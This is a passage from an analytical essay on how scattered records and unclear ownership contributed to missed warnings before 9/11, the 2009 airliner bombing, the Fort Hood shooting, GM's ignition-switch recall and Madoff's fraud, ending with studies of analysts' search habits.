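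Betts's account fits the August briefing well but the case of the two hijackers badly. The cable reporting that a suspected al-Qaeda operative had flown to Los Angeles was not very ambiguous, and no leader had the chance to misjudge it. It stopped several levels lower, among people who had no clear duty to act on it.

In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart blamed the CIA and FBI's failure to adapt when the Cold War ended and terrorism became a greater threat. Official studies had recommended hundreds of changes during the 1990s, but the government never made most of them. She attributed this to the difficulty organisations have in changing themselves, the interests of officials and politicians who gained little from reform, and the division of power in Washington. As a result, the agencies kept structures, cultures and career incentives that suited their old work. Zegart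 counted 23 missed opportunities to disrupt the 11 September plot.

The CIA's handling of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised the attacks, supports her. Because he was already under indictment, the agency assigned his case to a branch that tracked down fugitives and did no analysis. In spring 2001 CIA analysts were studying reports about a plotter called Mukhtar. In June a source described Mohammed recruiting people to travel to the United States, and on 28 August a cable reported that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar. No unit was responsible for connecting these reports, and nobody connected them.

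Zegart's count starts from a failure, so it leaves out similar cables and memos that went unanswered but led to no harm. Perrow saw the same weakness in accident investigations. Some of the 23 cases, including the Phoenix memo, also offered only a slim chance of stopping anything.

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, avoided part of this problem by studying attacks that intelligence had helped to prevent as well as those it had missed. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he found that general warnings rarely led to action, however many there were. Prevention required precise, tactical warning of a particular attack and leaders willing to listen. Dahl therefore doubted that joining more fragments would solve the problem, since vague reports may remain vague when combined. On this view, agencies should work harder to collect specific information, for instance from informants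 and local police.

His argument explains why the warnings of summer 2001 had so little effect inside the United States. But combining records can produce a specific warning. Together, the CIA's cables and the immigration records provided two names and a date of entry, which might have led agents to other members of the plot. Leaders' willingness to listen is also hard to judge apart from the outcome, because those who acted in time will always look more receptive than those who did not.

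*Intelligence Failures*, a 2005 paper by the economist Luis Garicano and the federal judge and economist Richard Posner, compares the September 11 attacks with the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and examines the drawbacks of sharing information. An agency that shares a good lead risks a leak and may lose the credit for any success, so its staff have reasons to hold back. Recipients have limited time to read what they are sent. Analysts who see each other's conclusions may also start to copy them, and agreement between agencies then no longer counts as independent confirmation. The Iraq error showed the danger of too much agreement, and a reform designed only to prevent another September 11 could increase that danger.

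One objection is that the most important item in 2001 would have taken almost no effort to share, since somebody had already written the draft about Mihdhar's visa. Garicano and Posner could fairly answer that a general rule of sharing such drafts would be burdensome, because an agency that followed it would send thousands. The FBI employee who tried to read all the CIA's cables had already found there were too many.

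### The airliner bomb of December 2009

Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, Congress relaxed the legal standard behind the wall. In 2004 the government set up the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts could see reports from many agencies. An attempted bombing on 25 December 2009 tested these changes. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. The device caught fire but did not explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

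His father had gone to the US embassy in Nigeria the month before, worried that his son had fallen in with extremists and gone to Yemen. The embassy reported this to Washington, and the Center added the son's name to its database of people with possible links to terrorism. Intelligence agencies also had fragments of information about a plot by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. Analysts at the CIA and the Center could see the father's warning and the fragments, but nobody connected the two.

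The White House published a summary of its own review in January 2010. It concluded that the government had enough information to potentially disrupt the plot, and that agencies had mainly failed to connect and understand intelligence rather than to share it. The agencies' computer systems did not do enough to help analysts match related reports. A misspelling of Abdulmutallab's name also led the State Department to believe at first that he had no valid US visa, when he did. The review found that no part of the counterterrorism system had taken responsibility for this threat and followed it through, and that the system had no working process for tracking what agencies had done about each lead.

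The Senate Intelligence Committee identified 14 points of failure and reached similar conclusions in May 2010. It found the search tools inadequate. A CIA name search was too limited to find the key reports, and some FBI analysts could not open all the relevant ones, so sharing was less complete than it looked. The Committee also found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats, even though the government had created the Center partly to do this.

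Betts could cite this case as proof that reform does not end such failures. The father had supplied a name, and the missing step was to connect it with the reports from Yemen, though Dahl could point out that nobody had a specific warning naming the flight. Wider access allowed the same analysts to see all these records, but none of them was assigned to look for the connection. Wider access may even have made that task easier to neglect, since each agency could reasonably assume that another was doing it.

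The watchlist rules also mattered. Officials did not think the father's warning was enough on its own to put his son on the list used to screen travellers, and keeping him off the aircraft would have required a place on the stricter no-fly list. A lower threshold might have stopped him even if nobody had connected the warning to other evidence, but it would also have stopped other people whose relatives had reported them. Under the existing threshold, somebody had to find the second piece of evidence, and the system could not reliably match even the son's name to his visa.

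## The FBI's search system before the Fort Hood shooting

On 5 November 2009, seven weeks before the attempted airliner bombing, US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people and wounded more than 40 at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. He received a death sentence in 2013, and the army executed him on 5 December 2026 (Slayton, 2026, *Army executes Nidal Hasan by firing squad*).

Between December 2008 and June 2009, Hasan exchanged 18 messages with Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher in Yemen who called for violence against the United States. FBI staff read all 18 before the shooting, but the investigator who had to decide whether Hasan was dangerous saw only the first two.

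The FBI's director asked William Webster, who had led both the FBI and the CIA, to find out what had gone wrong. The final report of the Webster Commission (2012) is unusually good evidence on how hard it was to retrieve information, because its investigators used the FBI's own systems to run the searches that staff had run or could have run.

### The lead from San Diego

The FBI's San Diego office was investigating Awlaki, and one agent and one analyst there read the messages it collected. On 17 December 2008 Hasan used the contact form on Awlaki's website to ask whether he would consider Muslim soldiers who had killed fellow American soldiers to be martyrs if they died. The agent asked colleagues to check whether the sender was in the military.

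Hasan's second message, on 1 January, was about Iran and Muslim unity, and the agent marked it as of no interest. On 7 January the agent searched for a reply from Awlaki to the first message and came across the second one again. This time he put both messages into a lead, a request for another office to look into something, and sent it to the Joint Terrorism Task Force in Washington, where Hasan worked at an army hospital. Such task forces combine FBI staff with investigators on loan from other agencies.

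The lead was "routine" and "discretionary", so Washington could decide what, if anything, to do about it. The Commission thought this reasonable, since neither message contained an overt threat. The San Diego agent also considered issuing a wider intelligence report, which could have alerted senior defence officials. But a colleague had misread "Comm Officer" in Hasan's military record as "communications officer" instead of "commissioned officer". The agent worried that a communications officer might see the report and learn of the investigation, so he did not issue it.

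The supervisor in Washington did not read the lead until 25 February, nearly 50 days later. He assigned it to an investigator on loan from the Defense Department, who first read it on 27 May. That was the ninetieth day, his deadline under informal FBI policy. He looked up Hasan's electronic personnel file, which contained praise for Hasan's research on Islam and military service and showed a recent promotion. Within four hours, he and the supervisor concluded that Hasan was not involved in terrorism and decided not to interview him or contact his commanders.

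The Commission's deputy chair told Congress that a search that day would have found 12 more messages from Hasan and two replies from Awlaki (Winter, 2012, *Lessons from Fort Hood*).

### What a search required

The messages were in a database of intercepted communications called DWS-EDMS. The Washington investigator said he did not know it existed, and he believed that only one member of his squad, an analyst, had access to it. The Defense Department investigator in San Diego who had helped identify Hasan had not heard of it either, and later learned that fewer than half of his squad had. Before they could use the database, staff had to take three courses on the legal rules for handling its contents, none of which taught them how to search it.

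The Washington investigator searched the FBI's general case system for Hasan's email address and found only the lead. He assumed that San Diego would have put any other important messages there. His mistake was easy to make, because an empty result looks the same whether a record doesn't exist or is in another system.

People who knew about DWS-EDMS had other difficulties. Each FBI database had its own password and search tool. When the Commission searched the full text of DWS-EDMS for Hasan's email address, the search returned only nine of the 18 messages, although all of them contained it. The search missed messages in which other characters, such as angle brackets, were directly next to the address. A search for participants in a conversation found all 18. Searches could take 20 seconds or longer, and some failed. An experienced agent said the delays discouraged people from searching.

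Still, 20 seconds is not long for a terrorism inquiry, and the investigator could have asked his squad's analyst to run the search if he had known the database existed. His not knowing was a much greater obstacle than the 20 seconds, which is consistent with Borgatti and Cross's results.

### Eighteen messages among seven thousand

The San Diego agent and analyst had access to the database and had read every message, but they did not connect the later ones to the lead.

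Between Hasan's first and last messages, the agent and the analyst reviewed 7,143 documents in the Awlaki investigation, or nearly 8,000 by another count in the same report. They averaged 65 to 70 documents per working day, and the average reached 132 in some periods. The agent spent about three hours a day reading them, and the analyst spent about 40% of his time on the investigation. Only about one document in 400 was part of the correspondence between Hasan and Awlaki.

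When San Diego sent the lead, the database could not match a new message to an old one from the same person. A reviewer had to remember the name, find it in private notes or decide to run a search. The agent relied on memory and notes, while the analyst kept a spreadsheet. Neither recorded Hasan's name or address, because they considered him Washington's responsibility and saw no real connection between him and their Awlaki investigation. An upgrade in February 2009 added some ways to track messages, but the database still did not link them automatically.

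They therefore judged each message more or less by itself. On 31 May, Hasan wrote about a speaker who defended suicide bombing, and said the logic seemed to make sense to him. The agent marked the message as of no interest because he thought Hasan was describing someone else's opinion. The Commission hinted that it disagreed, but said it could not judge such decisions without the context of the thousands of other documents. It also cited research in which trained reviewers identified only about 75% of relevant documents.

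The agent dismissed the message of 1 January when he read it alone, but included it in the lead when he read it with the first message. He might have changed his mind about some of the later messages too if he had seen them together.

### Two offices and no owner

When Washington's assessment reached San Diego in June, the agent thought it was "slim". A colleague found it so strange that he suspected Hasan was an informant for the Washington office. The agent knew the Washington supervisor but did not call him. He asked the Defense Department investigator on his own task force to raise the matter, because he did not want to seem heavy-handed with a military investigator. Washington's investigator replied that the lead had been discretionary and offered to reassess Hasan if San Diego had more information.

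By then San Diego's staff had read 13 more messages from Hasan and both of Awlaki's replies, but nobody searched for them. Washington had written that it had reviewed FBI databases and that Hasan's messages were "to date, unanswered", so San Diego believed Washington had checked. Washington expected San Diego to forward any new messages that mattered.

The San Diego investigator recalled one more call, in which his counterpart said Hasan was "politically sensitive" for the Washington office. The counterpart did not remember the call, and the FBI had no record of it. The San Diego office then dropped the matter.

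The office that received a lead was customarily responsible for it, but no written policy required this. San Diego thought Hasan was Washington's responsibility, while Washington treated him as part of San Diego's investigation. The FBI usually settled disputes between offices by referring them to more senior officials, but neither office did so. An office that was clearly responsible for Hasan would have had a reason to keep looking for new messages after the lead was sent.

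Having such an owner mattered even more than acting quickly. If Washington had assessed Hasan and searched the database within a week of receiving the lead, it would have found only the two messages it already had, because Hasan did not send the third until 16 January. To find later messages, somebody had to repeat the search, or the system had to send an alert when he wrote again.

### Would the missing messages have changed the outcome?

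A complete search on 27 May would probably have led Washington to investigate further. The supervisor later said he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the additional messages. Hindsight bias may have influenced his answer, but evidence from before the shooting is stronger. Washington's written conclusion relied partly on the mistaken belief that Awlaki had not replied, when he had replied twice. The supervisor had also asked whether the investigator had checked all the FBI's databases, and the investigator had said yes.

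The missing messages would also have weakened the belief that Hasan was only doing research. In them he offered Awlaki financial help and asked him to recommend a wife. On 24 September, six weeks before the shooting, FBI headquarters sent out a list of minimum checks for terrorism cases, which included searching DWS-EDMS when a subject may have emailed someone under investigation. The list did not take effect until 15 November, but it shows that the FBI already considered such a search basic.

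Bad judgement also played a part. *NCTC to McCaul Ft Hood terror attack was hard learned lesson*, a press release from the office of Rep. McCaul, a Texas congressman, blames the FBI's "unwillingness to investigate" and points to Washington's worries about Hasan's career and about political sensitivity. The release overstates San Diego's requests by calling them urgent, since the lead was routine. But the Commission also criticised the decision not to interview Hasan. Washington feared that an interview would reveal that the FBI was reading Awlaki's messages, yet agents often interview people under a pretext. The Commission thought the lead deserved more than a records check, even if Washington had only the two original messages.

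Washington could have done better with the evidence it had, but the missing messages would have made doing nothing much harder to justify. I think information friction explains the weak assessment better than poor judgement does, because the judgement depended on a false belief about what the FBI's records contained.

It is much less certain that a fuller investigation would have prevented the attack. The Commission wrote, "We choose not to speculate", and its findings support that caution. None of the messages contained an overt threat or suggested imminent violence. Apart from the messages, the Commission found nothing in the FBI's main databases that investigators could have acted on. It also read the surviving emails from Hasan's personal account for the two weeks before the shooting and found no evidence of an imminent attack. Hasan bought a handgun on 31 July and learned in October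 that the army would send him to Afghanistan, so an interview in June might have taken place before he had planned an attack.

An investigation could still have brought the FBI into contact with Hasan's commanders. Their local files, which the Washington investigator could not open, showed that he ranked in the bottom quarter of his training programmes, had been on probation and often missed work. But the army had promoted him despite having those files. The evidence supports the modest conclusion of a separate intelligence panel, which found missed opportunities that "could have increased the odds of detecting" Hasan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*.

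### What the FBI changed

The Commission made 18 recommendations. It wanted the FBI to improve search by combining its databases, buying newer hardware and acquiring tools that find documents with similar meanings even when the words differ. It also wanted someone to check samples of reviewers' decisions. Investigators on loan would have to learn the main databases before taking charge of any lead. A written policy would make the office that received a lead responsible for it, and give that office two weeks to assign the lead and normally 90 days to complete it. Disputes would go up the chain of command.

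The Commission also considered whether changes the FBI had already introduced would have helped in Hasan's case.

| Change | Likely effect in Hasan's case, according to the Commission |
|---|---|
| The FBI tells the Defense Department about terrorism inquiries into its personnel | Uncertain, because it depends on what the department would have done |
| Offices can no longer send discretionary leads | None: Washington would have taken the same steps |
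| Staff must carry out a minimum set of checks, including a search of DWS-EDMS | Possibly significant |
| The database automatically links certain emails | Limited, because Hasan sent his first seven messages through a web form |
| Users can flag communications across different cases | Partial: it would have caught some of the messages but not others |

The most promising change was an instruction to search, which required no new technology. The automatic link would have missed the two messages in the lead, so even a well-designed alert needs testing on the kinds of records people actually receive.

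In August 2012, the FBI's head of national security told Congress that the FBI agreed with the principles behind all 18 of the Webster Commission's recommendations (Giuliano, 2012, *The Report of the William Webster Commission on the FBI*). The bureau had issued written deadlines for leads and made the office that received a lead responsible for it. If two offices could not agree, the head of the Counterterrorism Division would decide. Investigators on loan to a task force had to complete database training within 90 days of joining.

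The FBI did not fully accept one recommendation, that investigators on loan from another agency should never lead a case about one of that agency's employees. It said it would decide case by case, because these investigators know their agency's systems and procedures. The Commission had worried about their loyalties because the investigator in Washington may have been too concerned about Hasan's military career.

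The FBI had also introduced a tool for searching its most important databases with a single log-on. The Commission called it a "somewhat superficial solution" because the databases remained separate. But it also shows users when there are results in a database they don't have permission to open. The Washington investigator could have used it to learn that there were more messages, even without knowing that DWS-EDMS existed.

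## Two US regulators that held the evidence: the ignition switch and Madoff

The investigator who cleared Hasan never saw most of his messages. Staff at two US regulators had much more of the evidence, but each agency still missed a danger for years. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require carmakers to recall unsafe vehicles, received complaints about a faulty ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars for more than a decade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, received complaints about the investment manager Bernard Madoff from 1992 until he confessed to fraud in 2008.

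In both cases, records were scattered, but staff also read the right document and lacked the expertise to understand it. Lack of expertise is therefore a rival explanation to information friction.

### A new switch with an old part number

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which stopped the engine and cut power to the steering, brakes and air bags. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, out of 4,343 claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015).

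GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told the Senate that GM's engineers had known about the stalling from the start but did not consider it a safety issue. The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the air bags would fail when the key was in "accessory", so they treated the fault as an inconvenience and debated whether a repair was worth the cost.

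GM had a committee that could have corrected them, with engineers from different vehicle systems so that somebody would notice when a problem in one part affected another. According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), the committee received two proposed "best solutions" on 1 March 2005, neither of which improved the switch. The day before, GM had told its dealers, but not its customers, that drivers should take unnecessary items off their key chains.

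Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, had approved it in 2002 knowing that it fell short of GM's specification. In April 2006 he approved a stronger version but kept the old part number, against GM's rules. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that a GM investigator later noticed that the air bag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed. When asked in 2009, DeGiorgio said it had not. Fortune (2014) reported that he denied wrongdoing and said he did not remember authorising the change.

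A part number links a crashed car to the part's design and supplier, and to every other car with the same part. Such links can fail when one thing has two identifiers, as when the Tumbler Ridge shooter had two ChatGPT accounts. At GM, two different switches had the same part number, which gave investigators a good reason to reject the correct explanation, a faulty switch. If every model year had the same switch, the switch could hardly explain why the failures had stopped.

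The confusion lasted until 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took apart switches from different years and compared them. Valukas concluded that if others at GM had known about the change, they would very probably have finished their investigation much sooner and recalled the cars earlier. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) quotes his conclusion.

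The investigator's question supports Valukas's conclusion, because it shows that someone was looking for this fact years before it came out. But GM was slow even with good evidence. By 2011 its staff knew about a pattern of air bag failures and knew that the switch might be to blame, and its outside lawyers had warned that the delay could lead to punitive damages. After the discovery in 2013, GM took another ten months to start the recall. If it had moved at the same pace after a truthful answer in 2009, the recall would have come by the end of 2010. That estimate may be somewhat early, because the lawsuit may have made GM act faster in 2013 than it would have in 2009.

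A new part number would have protected GM from DeGiorgio's bad memory or dishonesty, because investigators could have seen the change in the parts records. WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain* notes that it would also have been a warning sign for federal regulators.

### What NHTSA had on file

Between January 2003 and February 2014, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the cars GM later recalled. GM also sent it about 15,600 field reports (technical accounts of problems with particular vehicles) and about 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries. These totals come from the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) and cover every kind of problem with the cars, so many of the records may have had nothing to do with the switch. But some described the fault exactly. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA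 a copy of a letter telling GM that the slightest touch could shut off the car in motion.

Such reports would have been hard to count because GM and NHTSA's contractors filed them under different headings. Carmakers had 24 broad codes for vehicles that may have more than 15,000 components.

| Date | What the record described | Code |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion shut off when the driver's knee hit the keys, twice at 65 mph | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
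| March 2005 | A Cobalt stalled on a highway when the driver's knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A GM bulletin warned that the key could turn by accident | Steering |
| May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice turned off when the driver's knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
| 2007 | A Cobalt crashed in Wisconsin and a state trooper suspected the switch | None of the listed systems |

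The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argued that the codes were too limited to identify this defect. NHTSA's first screener estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints from the public named the wrong part, and that about a quarter lacked enough detail to show whether there was a safety problem.

That screener alone read every complaint. Nearly 78,000 arrived in 2014, or about 330 per working day. The screener spent roughly half the day on other work, which in an eight-hour day left about 44 seconds per complaint. The recall may have raised the number that year, but even in 2013 the average was 214 a day. About 10% of complaints went on to eight advanced screeners, who were supposed to search for similar ones. Four admitted they did not do so consistently, in some cases because it took too long.

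Between the start of 2013 and the recall, 926 complaints about the affected cars arrived, and the first screener forwarded only 27 of them, or 3%. The screener gave engine problems a low priority, which may partly explain this, since stalling looks like an engine problem.

NHTSA also missed some evidence because of a file format. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's software for sorting field reports could not read. The auditors found 13 air bag reports from 2012 and 2013 that might have concerned the switch. NHTSA's staff had read only one of them before the recall and had not noticed that the software was skipping the others.

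A Wisconsin state trooper used NHTSA's website to connect the ignition switching off with the air bags failing to deploy. While investigating a fatal crash in which a 2005 Cobalt's air bags had not deployed, the trooper searched the site and found five complaints about Cobalts whose ignition switched off on the road. Three mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. The trooper's report, dated February 2007, concluded that the key had probably turned to "accessory" and prevented the air bags from deploying. The search worked because the trooper already had a specific question about the ignition.

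GM gave NHTSA the trooper's report that June. Two employees of the defects office reviewed it, but neither mentioned the switch finding in their notes. One of them, an air bag investigator, noticed that the car's data recorder had shown "accessory" but blamed the long delay between the first and final impacts. NHTSA's crash investigators had also named the switch as a possible cause. They told the auditors they had sent their report to the defects office in April 2007, but the office said its staff never reviewed it.

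NHTSA's own review, as summarised by the National Law Review, found that its staff did not realise the air bags had no power in the accessory position. Better search would therefore not have helped the two people who read the trooper's report. The gap in knowledge also made staff less likely to search, because complaints about ignition keys seem almost certain to be irrelevant to someone who studies air bags and doesn't know about the power supply.

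### Why NHTSA turned down the proposal

In September 2007 a screener proposed an investigation into air bags that failed to deploy in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. The proposal did not suggest the ignition switch as the cause, although its supporting papers included an interview with an owner who mentioned the crash investigators' report.

A panel of managers and staff rejected the proposal in November without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel thought the air bags had not deployed because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. The air bag investigator also argued against opening a case, based on a calculation that complaints were about as common as they were for similar cars.

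NHTSA's head of enforcement, who missed the meeting, wrote that the proposal looked like "one we want to jump on". The panel asked for someone to monitor the problem, and the job went to the screener who had made the proposal. The screener left NHTSA in 2008, and nobody took over the monitoring.

NHTSA had another opportunity after another fatal Cobalt crash in April 2009. It sent crash investigators, and two people in the defects office read their findings in February 2010. One reported nothing because screening was not his job. The other did not recall reading the findings, but said he would have noted only problems with engines, power trains and speed control, which were his area. As at Fort Hood, staff read the evidence but did not think the case was their responsibility.

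The defects office also demanded a lot of evidence. According to NHTSA's lawyers, the agency could force a recall by proving that a defect was serious and either common or traceable to a known cause. The manager in charge of the screeners wanted all three before anyone proposed an investigation, so screeners had to work out the cause first, which is much of what an investigation is for. Other managers disagreed with him, and screeners had no written guidance on how much evidence was enough.

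Managers preferred cases that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70% of investigations ended in one in 2011 and 2012. One manager feared that the office would lose credibility with carmakers if it opened investigations that didn't lead to recalls. In 2013 the office turned down 32 of 56 proposals on cars and other light vehicles, and recorded no reason for 18 of the 32. Screeners therefore had to guess what their managers wanted, and some stopped proposing cases similar to ones that had been turned down.

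NHTSA defended its decisions at first. David Friedman, its acting head, told Congress in *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) that staff had reviewed the data several times and judged the evidence insufficient. In a later review, the agency blamed GM for supplying little information and claiming legal privilege, but admitted that it had not pushed back, according to Automotive Fleet's *Safety Team to Help NHTSA Improve Defect Probes* (2015).

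The panel would probably have opened an investigation in 2007 if it had seen both the trooper's finding and an explanation that the "accessory" position cuts power to the air bags. The explanation would have weakened the panel's theory about seat belts and supplied the cause that the screeners' manager wanted. The head of enforcement's message, written more than six years before the recall, shows that at least one senior official was ready to act on less evidence. The trooper's report alone might not have been enough, because two employees had already read it without recognizing its importance.

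The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) attributes the failures to both information silos and staff who did not understand the cars they regulated. These two problems made each other worse. A GM engineer who knew how the air bags got their power could have explained the scattered reports in one sentence.

### Two examinations of Madoff

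Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying investors with other investors' money and calling it profit. After he confessed in December 2008, the SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had not caught him. Kotz reported his findings in the 477-page *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009) and summarised them for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009).

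The SEC had received six substantive complaints. Harry Markopolos, a former money manager, sent versions of the most detailed one in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs, among them returns that were impossibly steady. Another was the enormous volume of options that Madoff supposedly traded. (Options are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price.)

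In 2004 SEC examiners came across internal emails in which employees of an investment firm had independently reached the same doubt. The employees reasoned that Madoff could not be trading his options on an exchange, because too few options changed hands there, or privately, because it was inconceivable that anyone would take the other side of such large deals. They concluded that he must be misrepresenting his trades.

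These emails led to one examination of Madoff, and a hedge fund manager's complaint led to another. Two SEC offices had the examinations open at the same time, and neither knew about the other's. They found out when Madoff told one team that the other team already had the information it was requesting. This was information friction in the strict sense, and a shared list of open examinations would have prevented it.

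It is much less clear that combining the two examinations would have exposed the fraud. Both teams focused on front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from them), and neither seriously tested whether Madoff was trading at all. SEC staff came close several times to checking the trades with an independent third party, which is the basic test for a suspected Ponzi scheme.

| Inquiry | Outside evidence | What SEC staff did |
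|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Records of the clearing house that would have held the shares | Took copies from Madoff instead of asking the clearing house |
| First examination, 2004–05 | Trading data from the brokers' own regulatory body | Drafted a request but did not send it, because the data would take too long to review |
| Second examination, 2004–05 | A financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that the account showed no activity, and did not follow it up |
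| Investigation from 2006 | The brokers' body again, on Madoff's options on one date | Learned that he had none, and took no further steps |
| Investigation from 2006 | The European firms supposedly on the other side of his trades | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

Friction played some part in these failures. The unsent request of 2004–05 is a clear example of how the effort of retrieving information gets in the way, and the examiners in the other office testified that their assistant director never shared the reply about the inactive account. But the assistant director had read that reply, and the investigators in 2006 read the one they received. Either reply should have alarmed anyone who understood what Madoff claimed to be doing.

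Madoff expected to be caught after he gave SEC examiners his account number at the clearing house. InvestmentNews' *SEC's left hand doesn't know what its right hand is doing* quotes an interview with Kotz in which Madoff recalled thinking that they would call on Monday morning and "this will be over". The account number was as good an identifier as a part number, and the SEC could have used it to compare the trades on Madoff's statements with the clearing house's records, but nobody called the clearing house.

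### Would joined records have exposed Madoff?

The investigation that began in 2006 is the best available test, because its staff had Markopolos's most detailed complaint from the start. The staff were relatively inexperienced and doubted the complaint almost immediately. They turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence and spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures. When Madoff told them in May 2006 that his returns came from a "gut feel" for the market, they accepted the answer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*.

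A team with the best document in the file did not test for a Ponzi scheme, so having each other's papers would probably not have led the teams of 2004 and 2005 to test for one. The strongest counterargument is that a single team would have had the hedge fund manager's complaint, the emails and the first two versions of Markopolos's complaint, all questioning whether Madoff's results were real. Together, they would have made front-running look like a poor explanation. However, the critics relied on much the same facts about Madoff's returns and trading volume, so their complaints were not fully independent. The SEC most needed someone who understood options well enough to follow the argument.

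Kotz believed that a competent examination at any time from 1992 would have uncovered the fraud. He reached this view after Madoff had confessed, so hindsight may have made the warning signs seem plainer. But several private firms that looked into Madoff before the confession saw the same signs and decided not to invest, even though they had no legal power to demand his records. Many other investors missed or ignored the signs. Some were reassured because the SEC had examined Madoff and found no fraud, and he cited the examinations to persuade hesitant investors.

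Kotz also looked for improper influence. An SEC official had a relationship with Madoff's niece and later married her, but Kotz found no sign that the relationship affected the examinations or that senior officials had interfered in them.

In both cases, outsiders had fewer records than the agency and still did better. The comparison is a little unfair to NHTSA, since the trooper had one wrecked car to explain while the screener had hundreds of complaints to read each day. The SEC has less of an excuse, because its staff were already examining Madoff.

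Better links between records would have helped far more in the GM case than in the Madoff case. An accurate part number would probably have brought the recall forward by years, and NHTSA had the pieces of a correct explanation in several files. The SEC's main failure was that its staff did not understand or test the evidence they had. A shared file would have kept two offices from duplicating each other's work, but a single examination run in the same way could easily have missed Madoff's fraud too.

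### What the two agencies changed

The SEC began reforms before Kotz reported. To deal with lost complaints and duplicate examinations, he planned to recommend that it record every tip, with the reason for acting or not acting on it, and log all examinations in a tracking system. Other measures dealt with expertise. People who knew the subject would review a tip before anyone dismissed it, and examiners would have to check a sample of trades with an outside party whenever a case involved specific allegations of fraud. This last rule is probably the most useful, because even an examiner who did not understand options could have followed it.

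NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations in June 2015. It said it had begun to track possible vehicle defects with a case management system that connects data from different sources, and to record the panel's decision on each one. Crash investigators now attended the panel's meetings. Staff were also to consider whether a symptom in one vehicle system could mean a critical failure in another, the connection they had missed in the Cobalt. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Formation of New NHTSA Safety Teams* (2015) announced three outside experts to advise on the changes, and a budget request that would roughly double the defects office's staff.

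In a follow-up audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had written a training plan in response to a 2011 recommendation but had still not carried it out. The auditors warned that staff might lack the skills to identify defects. Fixing the records also took longer than NHTSA had hoped. By 2023 the defects office had modernised its database, but it still had no integrated system for investigations and recalls, and did not consistently document the information it used to identify defects.

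## Experiments and policy changes that test the effect of search costs

Studies that gave similar people different access to records, or compared places before and after a rule changed, provide better evidence than inquiries into known failures. Such inquiries cannot show how often the same friction does no harm, or whether removing it would have helped. The most useful studies concern intelligence analysts, doctors and police officers rather than AI companies.

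### Analysts who stopped searching early

Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999), in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, watched ten professional intelligence analysts work on an unfamiliar question for the US Air Force. The analysts had to explain why the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, blew up soon after launch in 1996, and what the consequences might be. They had a database of about 2,000 articles, with a keyword search and a list of titles and dates. The researchers had judged nine of the articles especially useful.

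Every analyst missed some of the nine. They typed in a few keywords and added more if the list of results was too long. Almost nobody widened a search. Some said aloud that perhaps they should look for something else, but then didn't. In the eight searches that the researchers charted, the analysts ended up with 22 to 419 results, opened 4 to 29 articles and relied on no more than four.

Four of these eight analysts relied on at least one of the nine best articles, and four did not.

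| Average per analyst | Relied on a top article | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Articles read | 22 | 7 |
| Top articles in the final search results | 7 | 4 |
| Years of experience | 10.5 | 11 |

The first group also made fewer false statements when they presented their findings. The two groups had almost the same experience, and the difference in their search results could easily be due to chance. The groups differed most clearly in how long they kept reading. One analyst's final search returned eight of the nine best articles, but the analyst opened twelve others and none of the eight. A better search engine could have added only one more top article to that list. The analyst had to choose from titles and dates, which gave little indication of an article's value.

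Some false statements came from articles that were accurate when published but that later reports corrected. A reader who finds a record but not its correction can therefore be misled.

Patterson and colleagues call their statistics suggestive rather than confirmatory. They didn't assign any analysts to read for longer, so careful analysts may have both read more and made fewer mistakes. The analysts also knew it was an exercise, and may have stopped sooner than they would have in a real case. They didn't stop for lack of time, because the study allowed three to four hours and the slowest of the eight took 96 minutes. They seem to have stopped when they had an account that satisfied them, without knowing what they had missed.

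### Groups that do not pool what they know

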